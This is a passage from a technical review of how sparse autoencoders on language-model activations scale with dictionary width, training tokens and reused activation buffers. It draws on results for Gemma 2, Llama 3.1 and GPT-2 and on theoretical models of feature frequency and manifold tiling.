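The starting point probably matters more than the exponent. OpenAI's sweep gives another starting point, 2 billion tokens at 65,536 latents. With the same exponent, a million latents would then need about 12 billion tokens, fewer than Google used. The slowest run in that sweep took 7.9 billion tokens, and starting from there gives about 48 billion. These figures come from different language models and batch sizes, so they don't show that the Gemma dictionaries converged. But the claimed fourfold shortfall depends heavily on how many tokens the 16,384-latent dictionaries needed, which nobody has measured.

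Falling short of convergence is also different from wasting compute. The million-latent dictionaries used 256 times the compute of the narrowest ones. Following the convergence rule with that compute would have produced about 470,000 latents trained on 36 billion tokens. To compare the two, take the additive loss formula with the illustrative exponents used before ($\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.3$), and suppose a dictionary counts as converged when doubling its tokens would cut the loss above the floor by 5%. The comparison then comes out like this:

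| | Width | Tokens | Tokens per latent | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's choice | 1 million | 16 billion | 15,000 | 13% above a converged dictionary of this width |
| Same compute, converged | 470,000 | 36 billion | 75,000 | 4% above Google's choice |

On these assumptions, Google's split is close to compute-optimal for reconstruction. The narrower dictionary would have a 4% higher loss but five times as many tokens per latent, so Google's choice is harder to defend for someone who agrees with OpenAI that the latents are what matter.

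### Signs of undertraining in the released dictionaries

There is some direct evidence that the widest Gemma dictionaries needed more training. *The Geometric Wall* fitted a scaling law with a loss floor at six layers that had dictionaries of three or more widths. Before fitting, it removed points that no law of that form could produce, such as a wider dictionary with a higher loss than a narrower one at the same sparsity. It removed 19 of 212 points, mostly at 524,288 and 1 million latents. The paper describes this as consistent with the token schedule, since these two widths got the fewest tokens per latent.

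In the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, with about 50 active latents per token, dictionaries with 131,072 latents reconstructed web text worse than those with 16,384. The larger dictionaries trained on twice as many tokens, but only a quarter as many per latent. Too little training is a plausible explanation, since early layers converged more slowly in GPT-2 small, but *The Geometric Wall* doesn't test it.

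Milder undertraining would pass the filter and distort the fitted law. If the widest dictionaries stop training too early, the loss curve flattens at large widths, as it would near a floor. The distortion could be large because the fitted width exponent depends heavily on whether the fit includes a floor. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponent is between 0.12 and 0.23 without a floor, and between 0.38 and 0.40 with one. Training the widest dictionaries for longer could lower the fitted floor and change the exponent.

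*The Geometric Wall* argues that the token schedule doesn't undermine its main finding, because that finding concerns differences between layers. The activations at each layer form a cloud of points, and the cloud's intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which it locally extends) and curvature predict how fast the loss falls with width. The schedule was the same at each layer, which supports the argument. But if some layers need more tokens to converge, the same schedule leaves them further from convergence, and the number of tokens a layer needs could be related to its geometry. The paper therefore includes an experiment on artificial data.

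### The controlled experiment

The researchers generated 150 artificial point clouds in a 128-dimensional space. They drew each cloud's intrinsic dimension (from 4 to 16) and curvature independently, and made 13 clouds exactly flat as controls. For each cloud, they trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ at five widths from 256 to 4,096. Every training step used 2,048 new points per cloud, so no SAE reused data.

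At every width, the researchers measured the error on new points every 500 steps. They counted a cloud as converged once its error had improved by less than 1% over four consecutive measurements or had fallen below 0.001 of the normalised scale. Training at each width stopped when all clouds had converged or after 20,000 steps.

For the 113 curved clouds with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error at the largest width, which the paper uses as a stand-in for the floor, curvature explained 51% and intrinsic dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat clouds almost perfectly. So geometry can affect width scaling even when the token budget doesn't depend on width.

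The experiment is weaker evidence about Gemma's token shortfall. At the step limit, an SAE has seen about 41 million points, which is 160,000 per latent at the narrowest width and 10,000 at the widest. If many runs hit the limit, the widest SAEs would again have had the least training per latent. The learning rate also fell to 5% of its peak during training, which can make the error level off too early. The clouds are smooth and lack the rare features that a short run would probably harm most. *The Geometric Wall* identifies the next step as training every width to convergence on real activations at every layer.

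### Whether more width or tokens make latents more useful

On GPT-2 small, more width did seem to help. Gao and colleagues described each latent with short token patterns that could contain wildcards, used the patterns to simulate the latent's activations, and ran the rest of the model on the reconstruction. The model predicted better with wider and sparser dictionaries, so their latents were important to the model and simple enough to describe with such patterns.

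Lieberum and colleagues are more cautious about using the widest dictionary available. Their wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at a given level of sparsity, but they point out that a wide dictionary often uses its extra latents to split a feature the narrow one already had, or to represent frequent combinations of features, instead of learning new ones. It is unclear whether this makes a dictionary less useful in practice, and they note that there is no agreed measure of dictionary quality.

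*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, published by chanind-goodfire on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire, provides the most direct test of both width and tokens. It studies how much numerical precision training needs, and includes twelve dictionaries trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with widths spanning a factor of 16 and token budgets a factor of 8. All twelve have about 100 active latents per token and used the same low-precision settings. They were scored with SAEBench, a standard benchmark suite for SAEs, on 113 classification tasks, using one, two or five latents per task. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

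| Width $n$ | 114 million tokens | 227 million | 455 million | 909 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7853 | 0.7859 | 0.7835 | 0.7847 |
| 131,072 | 0.7895 | 0.7835 | 0.7918 | 0.7783 |
| 524,288 | 0.7775 | 0.7800 | 0.7747 | 0.7812 |

The scores range from 0.7747 to 0.7918. This 0.017 spread is smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect, which the author puts at 0.028. Two training runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084 in score, although their explained variance agreed to about one part in ten thousand, so most of the noise comes from fitting the classifiers.

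The table contains four pairs of dictionaries trained with equal compute, where one dictionary is four times as wide as the other and was trained on a quarter of the tokens. The wider dictionary scores higher in two pairs and lower in the other two, and the largest difference, 0.014, favours the narrower one. These benchmark scores give no reason to prefer more width or more tokens. A classifier on the raw activations reaches 0.926, so the SAE scores could have been much higher, although part of that gap exists because the SAE classifiers could use at most five latents.

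These results seem to contradict OpenAI's, where probe scores improved throughout training, but the Goodfire runs may be too short to show the same improvement. The longest has 909 million tokens, while the estimates above put convergence for 32,768 latents at 1.3 to 6.3 billion. OpenAI's scores for the 16-million-latent dictionary only began to change after 10 billion tokens, or about 600 per latent. Goodfire's 524,288-latent dictionaries covered that point, with about 220 to 1,700 tokens per latent, yet their scores barely changed, from 0.7775 to 0.7812. Either tokens per latent is the wrong way to compare the two projects, or the benchmark is too coarse to show the improvement. The Goodfire results also come from one layer of one small model, and ten of the twelve scores rest on a single run.

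The author's other test found large differences between the same twelve dictionaries. It measured error on the tokens that start a sequence, which training had excluded and on which Gemma's activations are about 14 times longer than usual. When trained on the fewest tokens, the narrowest dictionary had 8 times as much error there as on ordinary tokens. For 524,288 latents, the ratio was 270 with the fewest tokens and 5,508 with 455 million. The low-precision optimiser made this worse, but the ratio also rose from 2.8 to 17 between 32,768 and 131,072 latents in full-precision runs. Part of the increase comes from lower error on ordinary tokens, which raises the ratio even if error on the starting tokens stays the same. Even so, a wider dictionary trained for longer can have the same probe score and be far less reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

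## Reused activations and equal-compute comparisons on Llama 3.1

Goodfire's grid contained four pairs of dictionaries trained with equal compute, but its probe scores were too noisy to distinguish the dictionaries in each pair. Koriagin and colleagues trained a larger grid on Llama 3.1 8B to find out how few activations a researcher has to store. They scored it by EV, which barely changed between repeated runs in Goodfire's experiments. They don't compare wide and narrow dictionaries at equal compute, but their published results allow that comparison.

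### Unique activations and total tokens

The SAEs in the main grid are trained on residual stream activations from layer 15, about halfway through the model, collected while it processes ordinary web text. They are BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the highest-scoring latents across a batch of tokens, so each token has 32 active latents on average instead of exactly 32. The grid covers four widths from 16k to 128k and training budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens.

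For each of these twelve combinations, the researchers also varied the number of unique activations the SAE saw. They generated and stored a buffer of $U$ unique activations, then went through it $T/U$ times to reach the budget of $T$ tokens. They used eight values of $U/T$, from 1, where every activation is new, down to 1/128, for a total of 96 runs. The SAE's own compute is the same for all eight, because training on a repeated activation takes as many operations as training on a new one.

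*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already described reusing activations, with one to three training passes over 5 to 50 million activation vectors. The grid is useful because it holds total tokens fixed while varying the number of unique activations.

Replaying a buffer gives training more chances to fit the features in it, but can't add features that the buffer lacks. If tokens were independent, a buffer of $U$ activations would miss a feature that occurs with probability $p$ per token with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would be missing from 90% of buffers with 1 million activations and from 14% of those with 20 million. Nearby tokens in a text have related activations, so real buffers probably miss features more often than this.

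Very small buffers lowered EV substantially and left little benefit from extra width. With a budget of 128 million tokens, the 16k SAE reached an EV of 0.5801 on 1 million unique activations and 0.6393 on fresh activations throughout. The 64k SAE reached 0.5860 and 0.6648, respectively.

### How large a buffer each width needs

As the buffer grew, EV rose quickly and then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues count a buffer as sufficient if its EV is within 0.005 of the best on the same curve. The table gives the best EV for each width and budget, and the smallest sufficient buffer for the longest runs.

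| Width | EV, 128M tokens | EV, 640M tokens | EV, 1.28B tokens | Sufficient buffer at 1.28B | Passes over the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.6393 | 0.6522 | 0.6530 | 20M | 64 |
| 32k | 0.6610 | 0.6803 | 0.6810 | 40M | 32 |
| 64k | 0.6648 | 0.6995 | 0.7030 | 80M | 16 |
| 128k | 0.6730 | 0.7110 | 0.7197 | 160M | 8 |

The sufficient buffer doubles with each doubling of width, at about 1,200 unique activations per latent. It depends much less on the length of the run. The three narrower SAEs needed the same buffers at 640 million tokens as at 1.28 billion. Across the grid, reusing activations cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. One activation takes 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion take 9.5 TiB and 20 million take about 153 GiB.

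The 0.005 tolerance for lost EV exceeds the gain from doubling the tokens for every SAE except the 128k one. Going from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised EV by 0.0008 for the 16k SAE, 0.0007 for the 32k, 0.0035 for the 64k and 0.0087 for the 128k. Anyone who would double the tokens to gain 0.0035 shouldn't accept a loss of 0.005 to save disk space. At 640 million tokens, halving the tolerance doubled the sufficient buffer for every width except 64k.

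The plateau also appeared at an early and a late layer of Llama, on three sizes of the Qwen3 language model, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The sufficient buffer was 40 million activations for Python code, the same as for web text, and 80 million for mathematical text. All of these checks used 32k latents, so the finding that the sufficient buffer grows in proportion to width is based on four widths at one layer.

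### Wide and narrow dictionaries at equal compute

The two longer token budgets differ by a factor of two, as do neighbouring widths. Each of the three narrowest dictionaries trained on 1.28 billion tokens can therefore be compared with one that has twice the width and half the tokens, at the same $n \cdot T$. The comparison below is calculated from the published EV values.

| $n \cdot T$ | Narrow, long run | EV | Wide, short run | EV | Advantage of width |
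|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ | 16k on 1.28B | 0.6530 | 32k on 640M | 0.6803 | 0.027 |
| $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 32k on 1.28B | 0.6810 | 64k on 640M | 0.6995 | 0.019 |
| $8.4 \times 10^{13}$ | 64k on 1.28B | 0.7030 | 128k on 640M | 0.7110 | 0.008 |

The wider dictionary performs better in each pair, but by a shrinking margin. The narrow SAEs in the first two pairs had nearly stopped improving by 640 million tokens, so training them on another 640 million brought little improvement. The wide SAE in the third pair would still have improved considerably with more tokens.

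Wider SAEs stop doing better when each latent gets too few tokens. The 128k SAE trained on 128 million tokens, about 1,000 per latent, reached 0.6730. No other run used exactly that much compute, but linear interpolation between the measured budgets, on a logarithmic token axis, gives about 0.680 for a 64k SAE trained on 256 million tokens and about 0.678 for a 32k SAE trained on 512 million. The true values are probably a little higher, since the curves flatten as tokens increase.

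Doubling the width and halving the tokens helped when it left about 5,000 tokens per latent, but not when it left about 1,000. If the best ratio is similar at every budget, the optimum is between roughly 2,000 and 10,000 tokens per latent.

These are single runs, but the gaps in the table are many times larger than the difference Goodfire saw between two identical runs. The shared peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ is a bigger concern. OpenAI found that the largest usable rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so it is almost three times lower at 128k latents than at 16k. The fixed rate may therefore have suited some widths better than others.

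Dead latents could also affect the comparison. Koriagin and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss to reduce them but don't report how many latents died. If a large share of the 128k SAE's latents died in the shortest run, its low EV there would reflect the training recipe more than the width. It is mildly reassuring that He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, rarely found dead latents to be a problem in TopK SAEs with 32k and 128k latents on the same language model, even without an auxiliary loss. Their rule of thumb was that about 10% of latents could be silent over 100,000 tokens, a much shorter window than the usual 10 million.

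Higher EV doesn't necessarily mean new features, but He and colleagues found at least one new feature at layer 15. Their 128k SAE had a latent that activated only on Brexit, while the closest match in the 32k SAE was a general latent for historical movements.

### The fitted scaling law

Koriagin and colleagues fitted one formula to all 96 runs. For fresh activations it is

$$EV = 0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,T^{-0.477}$$

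The units aren't stated, but they appear to be thousands of latents for $n$ and millions of tokens for $T$. With those units, the formula reproduces all twelve best values of explained variance (EV) to within 0.013. The formula is the additive loss formula rewritten in terms of EV. The constant 0.760 is the EV that an unlimited dictionary trained on unlimited tokens would reach, which leaves 24% of the variance unexplained. OpenAI's fit for GPT-4 gave a floor on unexplained variance of about 20% with the same number of active latents.

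For reused activations, $T$ becomes an effective number of tokens, which the researchers adapted from work on language models trained on repeated text:

$$T_{eff} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{T}{U} - 1, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,n^{-0.526}$$

Here $R$ is the number of repeat passes and $R^*$ sets how many of them are useful. A repeated activation is worth nearly as much as a new one when $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, but further passes add almost nothing once $R$ is much larger. $R^*$ is about 24 for 16k latents and 8 for 128k, so wider dictionaries benefit from fewer repeat passes. A buffer of 20 million activations is worth at most about 500 million fresh tokens to the 16k SAE and about 180 million to the 128k SAE, no matter how long training runs.

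With fresh activations, the formula for the best split gives a width exponent of $0.477/(0.486 + 0.477) = 0.495$. The best width grows as $C^{0.495}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.505}$, so the two grow at nearly the same rate. Templeton and colleagues had found that the best width grew somewhat faster than the number of steps. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), which studies sparse language models trained on repeated data, minimises a formula of the same shape. There, sparsity changes the constants in front of the optimal sizes but not the exponents.

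A 64k SAE trained on 640 million tokens uses $n \cdot T \approx 4 \times 10^{13}$. For the same product, the fitted optimum is about 145k latents and 283 million tokens. That width is just beyond the widest dictionary in the grid, and the ratio of roughly 2,000 tokens per latent is at the bottom of the range suggested by the paired runs.

This optimum is hard to trust because the formula predicts an EV gain of 0.0046 over 64k latents, about the same as its typical error of 0.0048. The closest tested width, 128k, would need 320 million tokens at this budget, and nobody trained that SAE. If EV flattens smoothly as tokens increase, the measured runs imply that its EV would be between 0.695 and 0.702. The 64k SAE reached 0.6995, so the data don't show which of the two is better.

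The formula also predicts that extra tokens raise EV by the same amount at every width. Going from 128 million to 1.28 billion tokens should add 0.029 to each SAE's EV, but the measured gains were 0.014 at 16k latents, 0.020 at 32k, 0.038 at 64k and 0.047 at 128k. The formula therefore overestimates the EV of wide dictionaries trained on few tokens, the combination a compute-optimal split tends to select.

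Koriagin and colleagues saw the same weakness when they tested predictions on runs left out of the fit. A fit without the 640-million-token runs predicted them with a typical error of 0.0031. A fit without the 128k SAEs predicted them well at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurately at the shorter budgets, where those SAEs were undertrained.

A formula whose token term grows with width would fit these numbers better, and it would change the split. If the term depended only on tokens per latent, the width exponent would become $\beta/(\alpha + 2\beta)$, which is below one half for any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best number of tokens would then grow faster than the best width, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. Nobody has published that fit, so the near-even split is best read as a property of the additive formula on this grid.

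### The compute needed to generate activations

All of these comparisons count only the SAE's compute. Someone also has to run the language model to produce the activations, and Koriagin and colleagues give an idealised ratio for how much total compute replay saves:

$$\frac{T\,(C_{gen} + C_{SAE})}{U\,C_{gen} + T\,C_{SAE}}$$

$C_{gen}$ is the compute needed to generate one activation, and $C_{SAE}$ is the compute needed to train the SAE on it once. The ratio approaches $T/U$, the saving in storage, when generation takes most of the compute. They didn't measure running times, but a rough estimate for their setup is possible.

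Computing a layer 15 activation uses about half of Llama's 8 billion weights, at two operations per weight, which comes to about $8 \times 10^9$ operations per token. Training an SAE with $n$ latents without sparse kernels takes $12dn$ operations per token. With $d = 4{,}096$, that is about $0.8 \times 10^9$ for 16k latents and $6.4 \times 10^9$ for 128k. Generating one activation therefore takes as much compute as training about 160,000 latents on it, which is more than any SAE in the grid has.

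With fresh activations, total compute is then proportional to $T(n + 160{,}000)$ instead of $nT$, so the pairs in the earlier table no longer have equal compute. In each pair, the wide SAE would need only 55% to 64% of the narrow one's total compute, and it still has the higher EV. Each token now requires a large fixed amount of compute, and extra latents add relatively little until the width approaches 160,000. With the total compute of a 64k SAE trained on 640 million fresh tokens, the fitted law's optimum moves from 145k latents to about 335k, trained on about 290 million tokens. That width is two and a half times the widest tested, so only the direction of the shift is believable.

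Replay removes most of this effect. The table applies the ratio to three combinations from the grid, first with a plain SAE implementation and then with the largest saving that OpenAI's sparse kernels could give.

| SAE | Buffer | Storage saving | Total compute saving, plain | Total compute saving, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k on 1.28B | 20M | 64× | 9.5× | 31× |
| 64k on 640M | 80M | 8× | 2.7× | 5.6× |
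| 128k on 1.28B | 160M | 8× | 1.9× | 4.4× |

The saving is largest for narrow dictionaries, where generating activations takes most of the compute. With the recommended buffers and a plain implementation, the wide SAE in each of the first two equal-compute pairs needs about 13% more total compute than the narrow one because its buffer is twice as large. In the third pair, both SAEs need the same size buffer, so their totals are equal. Once activations are reused, $n \cdot T$ is again a reasonable measure of compute.

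Disk space then limits width. At 1,200 activations per latent, each latent needs about 10 MB of stored activations, however long the run. If the trend continued to a million latents, eight times the largest width in the grid, the buffer would take about 9.5 TiB. A team that is short of disk but has plenty of GPU time should therefore lean towards narrower dictionaries and longer runs, though probably not by much. At 640 million tokens, the 128k SAE was still within 0.010 of its best EV with a buffer of 40 million activations, half the recommended size. Its EV was at least 0.701, higher than the 64k SAE reached with any buffer, though it used twice the SAE compute.

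Compressing activations also saves disk space. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, retrained SAEs on compressed GPT-2 activations and counted how many of the original latents reappeared. A latent counted as reappearing if its activations had a correlation above 0.9 with those of some latent in the new SAE. When only the random seed changed, 23% reappeared. Storing activations in 4 bits per number takes a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit format. With 4-bit storage, 38% of latents reappeared if the entries of each activation vector were first put on the same scale, and 16% if they weren't. The rescaled version therefore changed the latents less than a new seed did.

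Lieberum and colleagues note that generating activations during training is better than storing them when disk space or reading speed is limited, or when researchers know in advance exactly which SAEs they want, presumably because all of those SAEs can then train on the same stream of activations. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB of activations per second. To train their 256 Llama SAEs, He and colleagues used only a small buffer, which they refilled and reshuffled at regular intervals. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, supports both methods and reports that storage is much more efficient once training reuses the activations several times.

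### What explained variance leaves out

EV depends mostly on common features, so a buffer size chosen by EV could be too small for other purposes. Koriagin and colleagues tested this by running SAEBench on 24 SAEs with 16k to 64k latents, all trained for 640 million tokens. Accuracy on classification tasks hardly changed with buffer size. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts its activations, stayed high throughout.

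The researchers also looked for the buffer size at which each measure differed from its best value by at most 5% of its observed range. For automated interpretability, this was 40 million activations at 16k latents and 160 million at 32k and 64k, two to four times the buffer recommended on the basis of EV. But this criterion can be much stricter than the 0.005 tolerance. For the 16k SAE, it required 80 million activations on MSE, against 20 million for EV, even though MSE and EV measure the same error on different scales.

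With width and total tokens held fixed, reconstruction improved as the buffer gained more unique activations, but the absorbed fraction also rose at 32k and 64k latents. Absorption happens when a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one covers the case. For example, a latent for words beginning with S doesn't fire on "short" because another latent already represents that word. A more varied buffer may help an SAE learn more specific latents, which then take over cases from the general ones, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

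The most serious gap concerns which latents an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched their latents one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions matched the same reference latent, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million.

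Part of that contrast arises because Ghosh and colleagues score reconstruction against the lenient zero-activation baseline that OpenAI criticised. They also say that they hold the number of optimisation steps fixed and that they use each selected activation only once, which are hard to reconcile. It is therefore unclear whether runs with less data made fewer updates, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from more varied data and how much from longer training.

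Yeung's experiments partly separate the effect of more updates from that of new data. A GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents trained on a cache of 20 million activations, about 1,600 per latent. After 98 million total tokens, or about five passes through the cache, two SAEs with different seeds shared 33.3% of their latents, compared with 33.4% when they trained on fresh text throughout. Agreement rose from 23.0% in the shortest runs to 42.3% after about 16 passes through the same cache. For this small SAE, more updates made the latents more reproducible, and new data gave no further benefit at the one budget where Yeung tested it. These percentages include only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, so they don't cover the rare features that a small buffer is most likely to miss.

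## A frequency model of the tokens that rare features need

Fitted scaling laws describe how loss changes with width and tokens, but loss is a poor guide to rare features. A theoretical model of which features an SAE learns, and in what order, gives a separate estimate of how many tokens rare features need. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) develops such a model for width. It adapts the model in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among many subtasks, a few common and most rare.

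### Width and the most frequent features

Michaud and colleagues treat each activation vector as a sum of features, where feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. The loss on a token is then the sum of the losses on its features, and the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n$$

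Here $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE gives to feature $i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is present. Training reduces to dividing $n$ latents among the features.

In the simplest case, a feature is either on or off. The loss on it is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, because of the sparsity penalty, and further latents don't help. A latent for feature $i$ therefore saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the $n$ most frequent features. If frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the features left out contribute

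$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

so the part of the loss that width can remove falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. This is the width term of the additive formula, with an explanation for its exponent.

### Tokens for the rarest feature

The model describes fully trained SAEs and has no training tokens in it. The derivation that follows is an extension, not a result from the paper. Suppose a latent has to activate $M$ times to learn its feature. The rarest feature in the dictionary occurs about $p_n T$ times in $T$ tokens, so

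$$T = \frac{M}{p_n} \propto n^{1+\alpha}$$

Compute is proportional to $nT$, and therefore to $n^{2+\alpha}$, which gives

$$n \propto C^{\frac{1}{2+\alpha}}, \qquad T \propto C^{\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}}$$

The number of tokens grows faster than width for any positive $\alpha$. If every feature needs a fixed number of examples, the even split that Templeton and colleagues expected corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, where frequency is inversely proportional to rank.

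Brill's law for training data leads to the same split. For subtasks that are easy to learn once they appear in the data, the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, where $D$ is the number of examples. Using $\alpha$ as the width exponent and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ as the token exponent in the compute-optimal formula gives $n \propto C^{1/(2+\alpha)}$.

| $\alpha$ | Tokens needed for 8 times the width | Width with 100 times the compute | Tokens with 100 times the compute |
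|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×8 | ×10 | ×10 |
| 0.07 | ×9.3 | ×9.3 | ×10.8 |
| 0.2 | ×12 | ×8.1 | ×12 |
| 0.34 | ×16 | ×7.2 | ×14 |
| 0.5 | ×23 | ×6.3 | ×16 |

The value 0.2 is within the range of width exponents OpenAI fitted for GPT-4. Under OpenAI's $n^{0.65}$ rule, eight times the width needs only 3.9 times the tokens, about a third of the frequency model's figure. The values 0.07 and 0.34 are scaling exponents of language models. Michaud and colleagues offer them as a "highly speculative" guide, based on the idea that a language model's features are the subtasks it has learned.

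The paper's other estimate of $\alpha$ comes from how often latents activate in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Among latents ranked 100 to 10,000 by frequency, the log-log slope of frequency against rank is $-0.74$ in a dictionary with 16,000 latents and $-0.57$ in one with 32,000. The paper takes these slopes to mean that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7, which looks like a mistake. Since $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a slope of $-0.74$ means that $\alpha$ is $-0.26$, and the sum over features left out would then grow without limit. The slope may steepen among rarer latents, and latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies, as the paper warns, but these dictionaries don't provide a usable estimate of $\alpha$.

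### Why a converged run can leave rare latents undertrained

Average loss depends mostly on frequent features. In the model with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a million latents, the rarest half of the latents account for about 0.9% of what the dictionary captures, so the loss would be only slightly higher if none of them had learned anything.

This could explain why OpenAI's token counts grew so slowly. Suppose a run stops when doubling its tokens would reduce the loss by less than a fixed tolerance. As long as the dictionary has room for more features, the ones it would learn in the next doubling depend on how many tokens the run has already used, not on the width. Narrow dictionaries would train until they had learned every feature they could hold, so their tokens would grow as $n^{1.2}$. Beyond some width, all dictionaries would stop after the same number of tokens, with their rarest latents barely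 trained. A single power law fitted across both groups would have an exponent between 0 and 1.2, a range that includes OpenAI's 0.65. The falling learning rate explains this exponent at least as well, and there is no way to choose between the two explanations without a published tolerance.

The Llama results from Koriagin and colleagues fit the model no better. Under the model, their width exponent of 0.486 would imply a token exponent of about 0.33, but they measured 0.477. The buffer size they found sufficient also grew in proportion to width, while the model would require 22 times as many unique activations for eight times the width. However, their criterion was a tolerance in explained variance, which is also insensitive to rare features.

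### Where sublinear growth has to stop

Whatever the feature frequencies are, giving every latent $M$ activations takes at least $Mn/k$ tokens, which is linear in the width $n$. If $k$ latents are active on each token, the average latent activates on a fraction $k/n$ of tokens, and the rarest can't activate more often than the average. If training tokens grow only as $n^{0.65}$, the average latent's activation count shrinks as $n^{-0.35}$, which is why Gao and colleagues wrote that the trend "must break at some point".

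The average latent is far from the limit, but the rarest is much closer to it. The table extends the $n^{0.65}$ rule, starting from 2 billion tokens at 65,536 latents, with $k = 32$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

| Width | Tokens | Activations of the average latent | Activations of the rarest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 2 billion | 980,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 million | 12 billion | 370,000 | 4,400 |
| 16.8 million | 74 billion | 140,000 | 900 |
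| 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion | 33,000 | 90 |

The last column is accurate only to an order of magnitude, partly because a pure power law gives the few most common features a probability above 1. Even so, the average number of tokens per latent clearly doesn't show how unevenly latents are trained. A dictionary of 16.8 million latents looks well trained by that average, but its rarest latents have activated fewer than a thousand times.

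Gao and colleagues mention one exception in a footnote. With their initialisation, a TopK SAE of infinite width is already optimal before training, because some of its random directions match any activation almost exactly. Very wide SAEs could therefore need an exponent very slightly below 1. Gao and colleagues add that the effect sets in too slowly to matter at realistic scales, and the geometry of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations supports this. It would take more than $10^{47}$ random directions before one typically had a cosine similarity of even 0.5 with a given activation.

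### When latents tile a manifold

Some features are curved and multi-dimensional rather than on-or-off directions, and researchers call them manifolds. For example, a language model can represent the days of the week as points around a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents or with many, each active on a short arc, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling. Shorter arcs give a slightly lower loss.

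They model it by letting the loss on a feature fall as $n_i^{-\gamma}$ instead of dropping once. (The paper writes $\beta$ for this exponent, which here already stands for tokens.) At the best allocation, one more latent has to save the same loss wherever it goes, so $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\gamma)}$. What happens next depends on which exponent is smaller:

| | Loss | Features found |
|---|---|---|
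| $\alpha < \gamma$ | $n^{-\alpha}$ | proportional to $n$ |
| $\gamma < \alpha$ | $n^{-\gamma}$ | proportional to $n^{(1+\gamma)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

If $\gamma$ is smaller, the common manifolds keep absorbing latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, an SAE ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold and $\gamma$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

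Tiling also distorts a compute-optimal fit, because the loss keeps falling as a smooth power law in width even when the extra latents only cut a known feature into finer pieces. When tiling dominates, Brill's laws for width and for data both have the exponent $\gamma$, which makes the even split, $n \propto C^{0.5}$, optimal for loss. If the goal were to find discrete features with $\alpha = 0.5$, the optimal width under the model would be $n \propto C^{0.4}$, with more tokens. Tiling would produce the nearly equal exponents found on Llama, but so could many other mechanisms.

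### Whether real dictionaries do this

Michaud and colleagues write that they "do not resolve" whether real SAEs are in the tiling regime, since nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of the manifolds. They trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to see which shapes lead to tiling. Points on the surface of a sphere did. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and $\gamma$ was about 0.05 for dimensions 6 to 8. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would for a feature that can be weakly or strongly present, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling.

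They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope. If many latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should be nearly parallel, but few latents had a neighbour that close. In the dictionaries with any such latents, 10 to 100 had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They examined one of these dictionaries, which had 262,000 latents, and all of those neighbours were dead. An SAE on an image-recognition network had many more near-parallel latents, though these may be duplicates.

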